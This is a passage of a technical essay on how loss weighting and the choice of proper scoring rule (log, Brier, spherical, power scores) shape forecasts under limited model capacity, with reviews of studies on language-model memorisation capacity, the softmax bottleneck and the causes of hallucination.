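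Input weights change the optimum within a restricted model class, often by more than a change of loss would. If the exception makes up one input in a thousand and those inputs get a weight of 100, the gain from learning it rises 42-fold under log loss and 91-fold under Brier loss. The gain from predicting an unweighted coin toss elsewhere stays the same. Without weights, switching from Brier to log loss would raise the relative value of the exception only about threefold.

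Input weights can still distort the forecasts of a model that fails to learn the exception. Such a model gives every input the same forecast, and the forecast that minimizes the weighted loss is the weighted average, 0.1/(0.1 + 0.999), or 9.1%, although the true average is 0.1%. The loss is proper, but the model is calibrated for the reweighted population, not the real one.

### Weighting the outcomes

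A weight on the outcome changes the target even for a model with unlimited capacity. If we multiply the loss by w whenever the event happens, the expected loss at one input is

wη ℓ(1, q) + (1 − η) ℓ(0, q).

Apart from a constant factor, this is the ordinary expected loss for an event with probability wη/(wη + 1 − η), so that probability is the best forecast. The weight w multiplies the odds. With a weight of 100, a true probability of 0.001 becomes a forecast of 0.091. *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers* (Goto, 2026) credits this formula to Elkan and gives the inverse, η = q/(q + w(1 − q)), which recovers the true probability.

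The same distortion affects forecasts of quantities. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) recounts a proof by Gneiting and Ranjan that when the loss is weighted by outcome, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is proportional to the weight times the true density. Judging forecasters only on extreme events gives every other outcome a weight of zero. The paper's simulation compared a perfect forecaster with an "extremist" who always adds 2.5 standard deviations of the overall outcome distribution to the mean forecast. Over all outcomes, the perfect forecaster had a log loss of 1.22 and the extremist 5.90. Over the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist had the lower loss, 1.88 compared with 2.30.

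A proper loss can emphasize the tail without this distortion. One example is the censored log loss that Martin and colleagues used for financial returns. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a version for the highest 5% of outcomes ranked the forecasters correctly, with a loss of 0.164 for the perfect forecaster and 2.205 for the extremist. For yes-or-no events, the loss with weight function 1/c plays a similar role. The one-in-a-million exception counts about twice as much under this loss as under log loss.

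Weighting the outcomes and then correcting the forecasts does not bring a restricted model back to where it started. If p is the corrected probability, substituting the formula above into weighted log loss gives a proper loss for p with the weight function

w / [p(1 − p)(1 + (w − 1)p)].

With w = 100, this weight is 91 times that of ordinary log loss at a threshold of 0.001, but only twice as large at one half. Weighting and then correcting therefore tailors the loss to low thresholds. The correction restores the right target, but the model still uses more of its capacity to distinguish low probabilities from one another.

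In practice, many people skip the correction. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews work on SMOTE, a method that balances a data set by creating synthetic examples of the rare outcome between real ones. Balancing affects forecasts much as weighting does, and the review describes several studies in which it made models overestimate the rare outcome. Moving the decision threshold changes the decisions in the same way without changing the probabilities. None of the 71 empirical studies in the review's sample reported a measure of calibration.

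The inverse formula also assumes that training has produced the full shift. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) notes that an equivalent formula for data with some common cases removed is exact for a perfect model but does not account for the model's errors. Goto measured the size of this problem in a system that ranks 24 bank products for each customer, with weights from 78 to more than eight million depending on how rarely customers took up each product. Weighting cut a boosted-tree model's ranking score from 0.808 to 0.117. Applying the theoretical shift to the unweighted model reproduced only 23% of that drop, compared with 98% for a neural network on the same data.

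The tree model failed because huge weights can push the forecasts in its leaves, the final groups of inputs, almost to 1. If a leaf contains n₁ cases with the event and n₀ without, and cases with the event have weight w, the best weighted forecast is wn₁/(wn₁ + n₀). When w is in the millions, a single positive case can bring this close to 1. About 17% of the stored forecasts had rounded to exactly 1, so no formula could recover their order. Fitting a separate correction for each product on held-out data brought the score back up to 0.784, still slightly below that of the model trained without weights.

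### Why weights can fade

Weights can also have far less effect than the formula predicts. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, trained two kinds of tree model on five data sets and measured the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies. Weighting the outcomes to balance them raised this gap only from 0.052 to 0.058, while discarding common cases until the outcomes balanced raised it to 0.186. Liu concludes that the harm comes from altering the data, not from rebalancing the loss. Weighting probably also had little effect because one of the two models, a random forest, kept splitting its trees until each leaf contained only one kind of outcome, and the best forecast in such a leaf is 0 or 1 whatever the weight.

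Weighting some errors more heavily can lose its effect once a neural network fits all its training data. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to that number. The effect also faded when 5% of the training labels were wrong, because the networks could memorise those too.

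Byrd and Lipton contrast restricted models, where the importance weights help determine which errors remain, with networks that classify every training example correctly and so have no training errors to trade off.

Log loss still falls after that point because the network can keep making its forecasts more confident. For an example with a large log-odds score z in favour of the right answer, the loss is about e^(−z). Multiplying this loss by a weight w is the same as subtracting ln w from the score. Even a weight of 256 subtracts only 5.5, which matters less and less as the scores grow. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) shows that if a linear model can separate the two classes, gradient descent leads to the boundary with the widest margin between them, whatever the weights.

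Later work narrowed this finding. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) attribute the fading effect of weights to the exponential tail of log loss, not the size of the network. They replaced log loss with a loss that falls like 1/z^α as the score z grows. Under this loss, a weight rescales the score instead of shifting it, so its effect lasts. With weights, the new loss beat log loss by up to 9% in test accuracy. Byrd and Lipton had already found that penalizing large parameters, which stops the scores from growing without limit, restores some of the weights' effect.

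Weights can also help during training even if they don't change the end result. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) describes a small network trained on images of four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. With ordinary log loss, the network began to tell the two rare digits apart only around step 183. With weights, it had learned all four at similar rates by step 70.

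When engineers retrain only the last layer of a network, it often has too few parameters to fit every example, so loss weights still have an effect. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) calculate the weight on the rare class that equalises the error rates of two classes in a simplified model with squared loss. If 20% of examples belong to the rare class, the usual weight is 4, the ratio of the class sizes. With one parameter for every five examples, the weight needed to equalise the error rates is 7. With two or more parameters for every five examples, no finite weight equalises them.

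Unlike Byrd and Lipton's networks, a language model in pretraining, its initial training on a large body of text, usually can't predict every next word with certainty, so weighting the inputs can still trade some errors for others. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested input weights on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a fixed mix of seven parts general text to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight on mathematics raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 27.7% to 38.6%, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, from 31.4% to 32.3%. Larger weights raised the maths score further but eventually lowered the MMLU score.

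Limited capacity alone would not explain the improvement in both scores. If each model had reached the lowest weighted loss its capacity allowed, more weight on mathematics could not have reduced the loss on the other text. The doubled weight may instead have helped a training run that was still far from its optimum. However, test scores do not track loss exactly, and each figure comes from a single run. The decline in MMLU at larger weights is consistent with a trade-off between the two kinds of text.

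## How to tell whether a language model is short of capacity and what it drops

In pretraining, a language model predicts text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Its log losses on a document's tokens add up to the negative log of the probability it gives the whole document. Predicting the next token and fitting the distribution of whole documents are therefore the same objective, as Kalai and Vempala point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

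A model's average log loss on ordinary text does not show how far the model falls short. The loss is the regret plus the uncertainty in the text itself, and nobody knows how large that uncertainty is. To measure capacity, we need data whose uncertainty we know exactly.

### Capacity in bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random 64-token sequences. They drew each token independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits of information and each sequence 704. Random sequences contain no pattern to learn, so if a trained model's log loss on its training sequences is below 704 bits per sequence, the model must have stored the difference.

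The total a model stored rose with the size of the training set, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, the content of about 36,000 sequences. Across 16 designs, models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit precision, so doubling the precision added only 9%. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, since training may not find the best use of the parameters. In one comparison, a model had stored less by the end of training on the two largest data sets than on smaller ones, and Morris and colleagues expected more training to narrow the gap.

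Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and estimated that they store about two bits per parameter. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, later found about the same in small models trained from scratch. But when they fine-tuned a pretrained model by adding a small set of new parameters, it stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per new parameter. A parameter count is therefore only a rough guide to how much of any one kind of data a model will store.

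Even at the highest of these figures, a model can store only a tiny fraction of a modern training set word for word, so it has to rely on patterns. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per token. In their experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, and their loss on new text began to fall only after that.

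### Capacity as a budget

A model can have enough capacity for grammar but too little for random facts, which are facts it can't infer from anything else in the data. A rule such as subject–verb agreement takes little space and improves predictions in almost every sentence. A birthday takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, and helps only when the text mentions that birthday.

Guo and Li express the competition between structure and random facts as an inequality. If the two are independent, a model's information about the facts is at most its total information minus its information about structure. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented profiles. For people who appeared four times in training, a model with 253 million parameters got about 40% of the details right and one with 7.2 million got almost all of them wrong, but even the wrong profiles were grammatical.

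Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) work out in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* how an ideal learner would allocate a fixed number of bits. If a fact determines the next token at a fraction f of all positions, each bit of the fact that the model stores lowers its average log loss by f bits. This reduction per bit equals the fact's frequency, regardless of its size, and stays the same until the model has stored the whole fact.

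Ordinary web text has diminishing returns. Gu and colleagues assume that the lowest achievable loss on it is C + A·M^(−α), where M is the capacity spent on web text and A, C and α are constants. One more bit then lowers the loss by αA·M^(−α−1). Now suppose a share r of the training data consists of facts, each with frequency p within that share, and the rest is web text. The facts are worth storing only if

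rp > (1 − r) αA·M^(−α−1).

A small model uses all its capacity on web text, because each bit reduces the loss more there than it would if used to store facts. Once capacity passes the point where the two reductions are equal, every further bit goes to the facts until the model has stored them all. The model therefore goes abruptly from knowing almost none of the facts to knowing almost all of them. This condition also implies that the minimum frequency at which storing a fact reduces the loss more than using the same capacity on web text falls in proportion to M^(−α−1), where M is the model's capacity.

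To test this, Gu and colleagues mixed web text with biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. They counted an item as memorised if the model completed a sentence about it exactly. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training data, and it improved steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, recalled almost nothing when they made up 30% of the data, but about 80% of the items when they made up 40%. The shifts also appeared in the validation loss, so they do not come from counting only exact completions.

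When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, the smaller model recalled almost nothing from them even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. A model of the same size learned them when their share was higher, so total capacity was not the obstacle. The budget account explains this well, but it assumes perfect training. The number of steps needed to learn the biographies also rose steeply as their share fell, so slow optimisation may explain part of the threshold.

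Removing facts from the training data can increase the number a model learns. When Gu and colleagues trained the larger model on a random 56% of the biographies, each of which then appeared more often, it recalled about 40% of the full set. When they trained it on 62.5% of the biographies, it recalled almost none.

The theory also predicts how fast the threshold falls as models grow. Gu and colleagues fitted α = 0.283 to the loss on web text alone, which implies an exponent of 1.283. They then measured the threshold directly, using 10,000 biographies that appeared with very different frequencies, and found an exponent of 1.152. The measured exponent means that a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare, compared with the predicted 19 times.

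### Recall by model size and topic frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar relation in existing models. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked the 8,913 references the models produced, and each received a score between 0 and 1 for being real, accurate and relevant. One author co-founded the service, but the others checked a sample by hand and found no fabricated references among those it had passed.

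For the 16 models in the main analysis, which had between 1 and 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where σ is the logistic curve, P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of published works on the topic. Putting the two extreme topics into this formula gives:

| Model size | Topic with 1.2 million works | Topic with 32 works |
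|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Model size alone explains 42% of the variation in scores, and the full formula, which adds topic frequency, explains 60%. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median citation count among correctly recalled papers was 2,419 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter one.

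The smallest models kept the format of a reference but lost the content. A model with 1 billion parameters gave nine political science references, and eight of them were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Another model used the surname Smith in its references for all 24 topics.

According to the fitted formula, a model needs about twice as many parameters to get the same score on a topic with a tenth as many published works. The threshold that Gu and colleagues measured implies that a model needs about seven times as many parameters to learn a fact that is ten times rarer. The two figures may differ because a topic with more publications also has more separate facts to learn, so the frequency of each fact rises more slowly than the number of works. The results from Smith and colleagues are correlational, because they could not inspect the training data and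 newer models may differ in data quality as well as size. The biographies are better evidence of cause, because Gu and colleagues set the frequencies themselves.

Neither study varied the loss, so they cannot show what a model would drop under a different proper loss. The definitions suggest that it could drop different facts. Under log loss, learning equally frequent facts lowers the loss by the same amount per bit of storage, whatever their size. Under the general Brier formula, learning the result of a fair coin toss lowers the loss by 0.5 for one bit, while learning a birthday lowers it by 0.997 for 8.5 bits. The coin toss lowers the loss more than four times as much per bit, so an ideal learner with limited capacity would favour small facts over large ones.

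### Why models state falsehoods with confidence

Limited capacity is only one explanation for hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. Kalai and Vempala prove that a model with unlimited capacity would also hallucinate if it were calibrated. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, and assume that the training data contain no errors.

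Their argument starts from the Good–Turing estimate, under which the chance that the next fact is new is about equal to the share of training examples whose fact appeared exactly once. If that share is 20%, about 20% of the facts in future text will be absent from the training data. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements that were not in that data. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. In general, the hallucination rate is at least the share of training examples whose fact appeared exactly once, minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are usually small.

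This does not explain invented references to well-known articles, which appear many times in training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since the parameters must also encode many other kinds of information. The results of Smith and colleagues fit this suggestion.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They use the model's own probabilities to classify statements as valid or not, and show that

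error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ,

where the misclassification rate is measured on an equal mix of valid and wrong statements, the ratio compares the numbers of possible answers, and δ measures miscalibration. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later paper by the same four authors, again uses the Good–Turing estimate in its proofs.

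Log loss tends to make δ small because, as in the result of Błasiok and colleagues, a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by relabelling its outputs. Here, relabelling means multiplying every statement probability above some threshold by the same factor, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the size of the slope of the log loss where that factor equals 1, so training that can make such adjustments should remove most of δ. Hallucination is still avoidable, since a system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors, though it is not calibrated in this sense.

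The same inequality applies to models that are too restricted to classify well, whatever their training data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should be followed by "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" by "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so a trigram model assigns the same probabilities to the next word. If the two sentences are equally common, at least half of its completions are wrong.

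Guo and Li remove the problem of unseen facts by letting the model see every fact during training. The model has to distinguish these facts from a huge number of plausible falsehoods, with only b bits of memory per fact. They prove that under log loss, the best use of this memory is to give every fact the same high confidence. Most falsehoods then get zero confidence, but a fraction 2^(−b) of them get the same confidence as the facts.

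If a model has 10 bits of capacity per fact, about one falsehood in 1,024 looks like a fact to it. If there are 1,000 plausible falsehoods for every fact, the model accepts almost as many falsehoods as facts. If training gives equal total weight to facts and falsehoods, the model assigns 99.9% confidence to both the facts and the falsehoods it accepts. A stricter threshold does not help, because any threshold that rejects these falsehoods also rejects every fact.

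The theorem behind this result also applies to other losses, including Brier loss, but Guo and Li solve only the cases of log loss and of false acceptance and rejection rates. The answer could differ for Brier loss because it is bounded, so the best model under it might leave some facts out.

Guo and Li trained small models to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. As predicted, the models gave some false strings the same high confidence as the true ones, and they used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their losses. When Guo and Li fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on random identity numbers and on real book numbers, the excess was 14% to 22%. All these models learned from labelled true and false examples, so applying the results to ordinary next-token training is an inference.

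Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, add rules from which a model can infer further facts, such as that a father's mother is a grandmother. They split the information a model retains from its training data into three parts: the rules, the basic facts that the rules cannot supply, and a record of which examples were in the training set. Only the second part helps the model tell true basic facts from false ones. A model that must recognise every basic fact and has 10 nats (about 14.4 bits) of information per fact must also accept at least 0.0045% of falsehoods as true. If learning the rules uses 3 of those nats, the minimum rises about twentyfold, to 0.09%.

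In experiments by Xu and colleagues, models of a given size accepted more false basic facts when the number of rules rose from 16 to 6,400, even though the number of training examples stayed the same. Larger models were less affected. The researchers call this evidence qualitative because they did not measure how much information went to each part.

| Account | Assumes limited capacity? | Source of the falsehoods |
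|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala | No | Facts too rare for the model to have seen |
| Kalai and colleagues, arbitrary facts | No | The same, with questions and "I don't know" |
| Kalai and colleagues, poor models | Yes, or a poor fit | A model that cannot separate valid from invalid |
| Guo and Li | Yes | Too little memory per fact |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | Too little memory left after learning rules |

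We can often tell these causes apart by checking how many times a fact appeared in training. If a model makes an error on a fact it has seen thousands of times, as with the invented biographies, rarity in the Good–Turing sense is not the cause. If longer training on the same data corrects the error, optimisation was the cause. If only a larger model corrects it, capacity is the more likely cause, although larger models can also learn faster. If a fact appeared once or never, a larger model may not help.

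### Probability spread over wrong continuations

A language model can also produce falsehoods and nonsense by sampling tokens to which it gives very little probability. Nearly all language models convert their scores into probabilities with softmax, a function that never returns exactly zero, so every wrong token has some chance of being chosen. Xu and colleagues distinguish these errors from hallucination proper, in which the model gives a falsehood enough confidence for it to pass as a fact.

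Log loss encourages a model to spread its probability in this way, because leaving out something true costs more than including something false. Suppose one word comes next 99.9% of the time and a rare word comes next the other 0.1%. The regrets of two imperfect forecasts are:

| Forecast | Log regret (nats) | Brier regret |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the rare word one in a million | 0.0059 | 0.000002 |
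| Gives the rare word 0.1%, and a wrong word 0.1% too | 0.0010 | 0.000002 |

Leaving out the right word and including a wrong one at 0.1% are equally bad under Brier loss, but under log loss the omission is about six times as bad. A model trained with log loss would do better to include as many as five such wrong words than to leave out the right one.

Brier loss would not remove all of the spread. If the next word is certain and a model gives 1% of its probability to thousands of wrong words, its regret is 0.010 under log loss and 0.0001 under Brier loss. These are 1.5% and 0.02% of the gain from correctly predicting a fair coin toss, so Brier loss penalizes small probabilities on many wrong words even less than log loss does. Some of the spread would also occur under any strictly proper loss, because the trigram model has to give one forecast after "out of", and the best one is half "her"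 and half "his".

A small probability of wrong tokens adds up over a long text. If a model gives wrong tokens a total probability of 0.1% at each step, a 1,000-token text sampled from it has a 63% chance of containing at least one, even though this probability adds only 0.001 nats per token to the log loss. Many systems therefore exclude the least likely tokens when they generate text.

### Limits set by the output layer

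The last step of a language model can restrict its forecasts even if the rest of the network has plenty of capacity. The network summarises the text so far as a list of d numbers, h. Each token i has its own list of d numbers, wᵢ, which is the same in every context. The token's score is the sum of the products of the matching entries, wᵢ·h, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(wᵢ·h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h).

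The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is therefore (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h. With V tokens there are V − 1 independent ratios, but only the d numbers in h change with the context. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 design that Morris and colleagues used in some of their tests, has d = 1,600 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so it cannot produce every possible set of probabilities. This restriction is called the softmax bottleneck.

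The smallest example has d = 1 and three words, with w equal to −1, 0 and 1. Their scores are −h, 0 and h. For any h, one of the outer words scores at least as high as the middle word, and the middle word never gets more than a third of the probability. Training can change which word is in the middle, but one of the three always is. The same thing can happen with any d. If a token's list is a weighted average of other tokens' lists, its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so it can never be the single most likely token.

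The loss affects which compromise the model makes. Suppose the true probabilities of the three words in some context are 0%, 80% and 20%. The capacity-limited model's best forecast is about 24%, 32% and 44% under log loss, and 28%, 33% and 39% under Brier loss. Both forecasts give about a quarter of the probability to the first word, which is impossible, and far too little to the middle word.

Real models have thousands of dimensions, which may be enough to capture how the probabilities in real text vary, so counting dimensions alone can't show how much regret the bottleneck adds. To measure it, one could replace the output layer with a more flexible one, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and see how far the loss falls after retraining.

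## What happens when the token loss of a language model is changed

Developers almost always train language models with log loss on each token. Switching to another strictly proper loss can change which model is optimal within a class of limited capacity. It can also change the path of training, but longer training or better settings should remove any difference this causes.

### How hard each loss pushes against a confident error

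Training adjusts a model's logits, the raw scores that the logistic curve or softmax turns into probabilities. For a yes-or-no outcome, the derivative of a proper loss with respect to the logit is

(q − y) ω(q) q(1 − q).

If the event happens after a forecast of 0.001, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit has size 0.999 for log loss and 0.002 for Brier loss. The Brier loss is 0.998, almost its maximum, but it is nearly flat at this point, so a small change in the logit hardly reduces it. If gradient descent adjusted this logit alone, with the same small step size for both losses, raising the forecast from 0.001 to 0.5 would take about 65 times as many steps under Brier loss.

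With many tokens, let y_k be 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for every other. The derivative with respect to the logit of token k is q_k − y_k for log loss. For the general Brier formula it is

2q_k [(q_k − y_k) − Σⱼ qⱼ(qⱼ − yⱼ)].

Because of the factor q_k, Brier loss hardly moves the logit of any token to which the model gives a very low probability, even if it is the right token. The table gives the size of the derivative with respect to the right token's logit. The Brier figures use the general formula, whose scale is twice that of the two-outcome formula.

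| Forecast | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right token 50%, one wrong token 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Right token 0.1%, one wrong token 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.0040 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 tokens at 0.1% each | 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.032 |

The last row resembles the start of training, when a model gives every token about the same probability. With V tokens, the derivative is then close to 1 for log loss, 1/√V for spherical loss and 2/V for Brier loss. For a vocabulary of 32,000, it is close to 0.0056 for spherical loss and 0.00006 for Brier loss.

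Some optimisers, such as Adam, divide each gradient by its recent typical size. This cancels a difference in scale between two losses, but not differences between tokens within one run. Under Brier loss, the gradient on a token's own logit is more than a hundred times as large when the model gives that token a probability of 50% as when it gives it 0.1%. Under log loss, it is half as large.

The factor ω(q) q(1 − q) also appears in the first-order condition for the best logistic regression. The weighting that makes Brier training slow to correct confident errors therefore also gives those errors less weight in determining a restricted model's optimum. Either effect could leave more confident errors after Brier training, so finding more of them would not be enough to tell which effect was responsible.

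### Squared loss without softmax

Brier loss has this weak gradient only when combined with softmax or the logistic curve. *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) explains that the theory of composite losses separates a proper loss from its link, the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities. The canonical link for Brier loss is linear, so the derivative is proportional to q − y, as it is for log loss with the logistic curve.

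In *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, Hui and Belkin (2020) compared networks trained with squared loss and log loss. For squared loss, they removed the softmax layer, which seemed to impede training, and fitted the raw outputs to 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The networks trained with squared loss were at least as accurate as those trained with log loss in 22 of 28 combinations of network and data set in language, speech and vision. Hui and Belkin kept settings that earlier researchers had chosen for log loss, except for the learning rate and a rescaling of the loss for tasks with many classes.

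Two of the 28 tasks used language-modelling data. On text8, which has 27 possible characters, squared loss reached 73.2% accuracy and log loss 72.8%. On enwik8, which has 204 classes, log loss reached 77.5% and squared loss 76.7%.

Accuracy depends only on which output is largest, so these results do not measure how good the probabilities were. Without softmax, the outputs need not be positive or add up to one. For tasks with 1,000 classes, Hui and Belkin also multiplied the squared error on the right class by 15 and raised its target from 1 to 30. The best output for a class with true probability η is then 30 × 15η/(15η + 1 − η), so a class with a 1% chance gets 13% of the full target. This is the odds shift that comes from weighting outcomes, and it changes the probabilities but preserves the order of the classes and therefore the accuracy.

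The experiments show that squared loss can train large networks well with a suitable link function. They are weaker evidence about the optimum of a softmax model, because they changed the link function and the loss together.

### Brier and spherical loss with softmax

In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) kept softmax and changed the loss. As far as they knew, nobody had trained a language generator with a proper loss other than log loss. Computing the Brier loss of a whole sentence would require the probability of every possible sentence, so they applied the loss to each token. A model that gets every token probability right also gets every sentence probability right.

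They first trained Transformers, the standard kind of network for language, from scratch on three data sets: 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs, 35.8 million English–French pairs, and 311,000 news articles with summaries. On all three, the models trained with log loss learned fastest and scored best, those trained with spherical loss came second, and those trained with Brier loss learned slowest and scored worst.

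The sizes of the gradients at the start of training follow the same order, and Shao and colleagues suggest that the larger early gradient of log loss may have helped. They also warn that they took their hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, from earlier work that used log loss. Both explanations concern optimisation, so the comparison gives little evidence about which loss would have the best optimum after ideal training.

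Next, they trained with log loss and switched to another loss for the last part of the run, keeping the total number of steps the same. For English–German, they switched for the last 50,000 of 200,000 steps. They also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, pretrained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, with each loss on 52,000 instruction-following examples. The table gives BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The LLaMA rows are averages over four translation directions between English, German and Chinese.

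| Model and task | Log loss only | Switch to Brier | Switch to spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, English–German | 27.6 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Transformer, English–French | 41.9 | 42.5 | 42.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 17.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20.7 | 22.4 | 22.1 |

Switching also improved LLaMA-7B's summaries. Their ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, rose from 28.7 to 32.2 with Brier loss and to 30.9 with spherical loss. On a test of open-ended conversation, the models fine-tuned with these two losses did better overall, especially at extraction and reasoning, but the model fine-tuned with log loss did better at writing, role play and science questions.

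The starting point matters, since Brier loss did worst when used to train from scratch but improved a model already trained with log loss. By then the model probably gave most tokens enough probability for Brier loss to have a useful gradient.

The reason the switch helped is less clear. Shao and colleagues propose that all the losses lead towards the same optimum by different routes, and that changing the loss frees the model from a region where it was stuck. They also tracked the English–German model on test data during fine-tuning. Every measure fluctuated around its old value when they continued with log loss. Switching to Brier or spherical loss improved both of those losses and BLEU, but made log loss markedly worse.

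That pattern would be expected if the losses had different best-in-class optima and the model had started near the one for log loss. But overfitting could also have raised the log loss on test data. Switching back to log loss afterwards would help to decide between the explanations. Log loss should return to about its old value if the optima differ, but should end up lower than before the switch if the other loss had only moved the model out of a poor region.

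BLEU is a poor measure of how accurate a model's small probabilities are. Shao and colleagues produced the translations with beam search, which keeps only the few most probable partial sentences at each step. A model's BLEU score could therefore improve while its forecasts for unlikely tokens got worse.

#### Small probabilities and label smoothing

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues found that the small probabilities did matter. Label smoothing, a common defence against overfitting, moves a small share of the target probability from the observed token to all tokens equally. Suppose there are 100 tokens, the outcome is certain and the share is 10%. The smoothed target is then 90.1% for the right token and 0.1% for each of the others. A forecast of 100% for the right token has infinite expected log loss, but its expected loss is only 0.0099 above the minimum for Brier loss and about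 0.0001 above it for spherical loss, so those two losses give a model little incentive to keep the small probabilities.

The experiments used translations of TED talks into English from ten languages, with about 200,000 sentence pairs for each. Log loss with label smoothing had an average BLEU of 33.91. Plain Brier loss lowered this to 33.63, and adding smoothing to Brier loss raised it only to 33.80. The best score, 34.49, came from smoothed Brier loss with an added log penalty for tokens whose forecast probability was below the smoothed minimum.

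### Squared token supervision

Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026), in *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, compared losses by training models from the same starting point. Their models generate all the tokens in a passage together rather than one after another. They start from random noise and, over many steps, turn it into a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. At each step, the model forecasts a probability for every possible token at every position, and moves the numbers at each position towards the average of the token embeddings weighted by those probabilities.

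One existing method trains such a model by minimizing the squared distance between this average embedding and the true token's embedding. That loss is the same for any two forecasts with the same average, and many forecasts share an average because there are 50,257 tokens but only 768 numbers in each embedding. Jiang and colleagues instead applied Brier loss to the token probabilities, a method they call squared supervision of token identity.

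For each of two text collections, they started from one checkpoint trained with log loss and continued training it for 100,000 updates with each loss. They repeated every run with three random seeds. The models had about 171 million parameters for OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and 140 million for LM1B, a benchmark of short passages with a smaller vocabulary. The table gives two kinds of perplexity, for which lower is better. Generated-text perplexity measures how predictable the trained model's output is to another model, GPT-2 large. Held-out perplexity comes from an upper bound on the trained model's own log loss on real text. All the runs in the table kept the embeddings fixed.

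| Loss in continued training | Generated text, OpenWebText | Held-out text, OpenWebText | Generated text, LM1B | Held-out text, LM1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 53.6 | **38.4** | 89.9 | **46.4** |
| Squared distance between embeddings | 43.7 | 40.4 | 83.6 | 54.4 |
| Brier | **34.9** | 41.6 | **80.1** | 55.5 |

Brier loss produced the most predictable generated text, while log loss predicted real text best by the log measure. On LM1B, the gap in held-out perplexity corresponds to 0.18 nats per token. Under a second method of calculating held-out perplexity, which does not give a bound, Brier loss did slightly better on OpenWebText, but log loss still did better on LM1B.

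The runs started from the same checkpoint and had equal training budgets, so differences in starting point or training length can't explain the results. The results are consistent with each loss having a different optimum within the model class, but 100,000 updates may not have been enough for any run to reach its optimum. More predictable text is also not necessarily better, since a model can produce it by repeating itself. Jiang and colleagues report that the losses led to different trade-offs between quality and diversity. Results for this kind of model may not carry over to next-token prediction.

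### Power scores

Power scores are a family of strictly proper scores that runs from log to Brier. As a loss on the token that occurred, y, the member with parameter α is

−α q_y^(α−1) + (α − 1) Σⱼ qⱼ^α, for α above 1.

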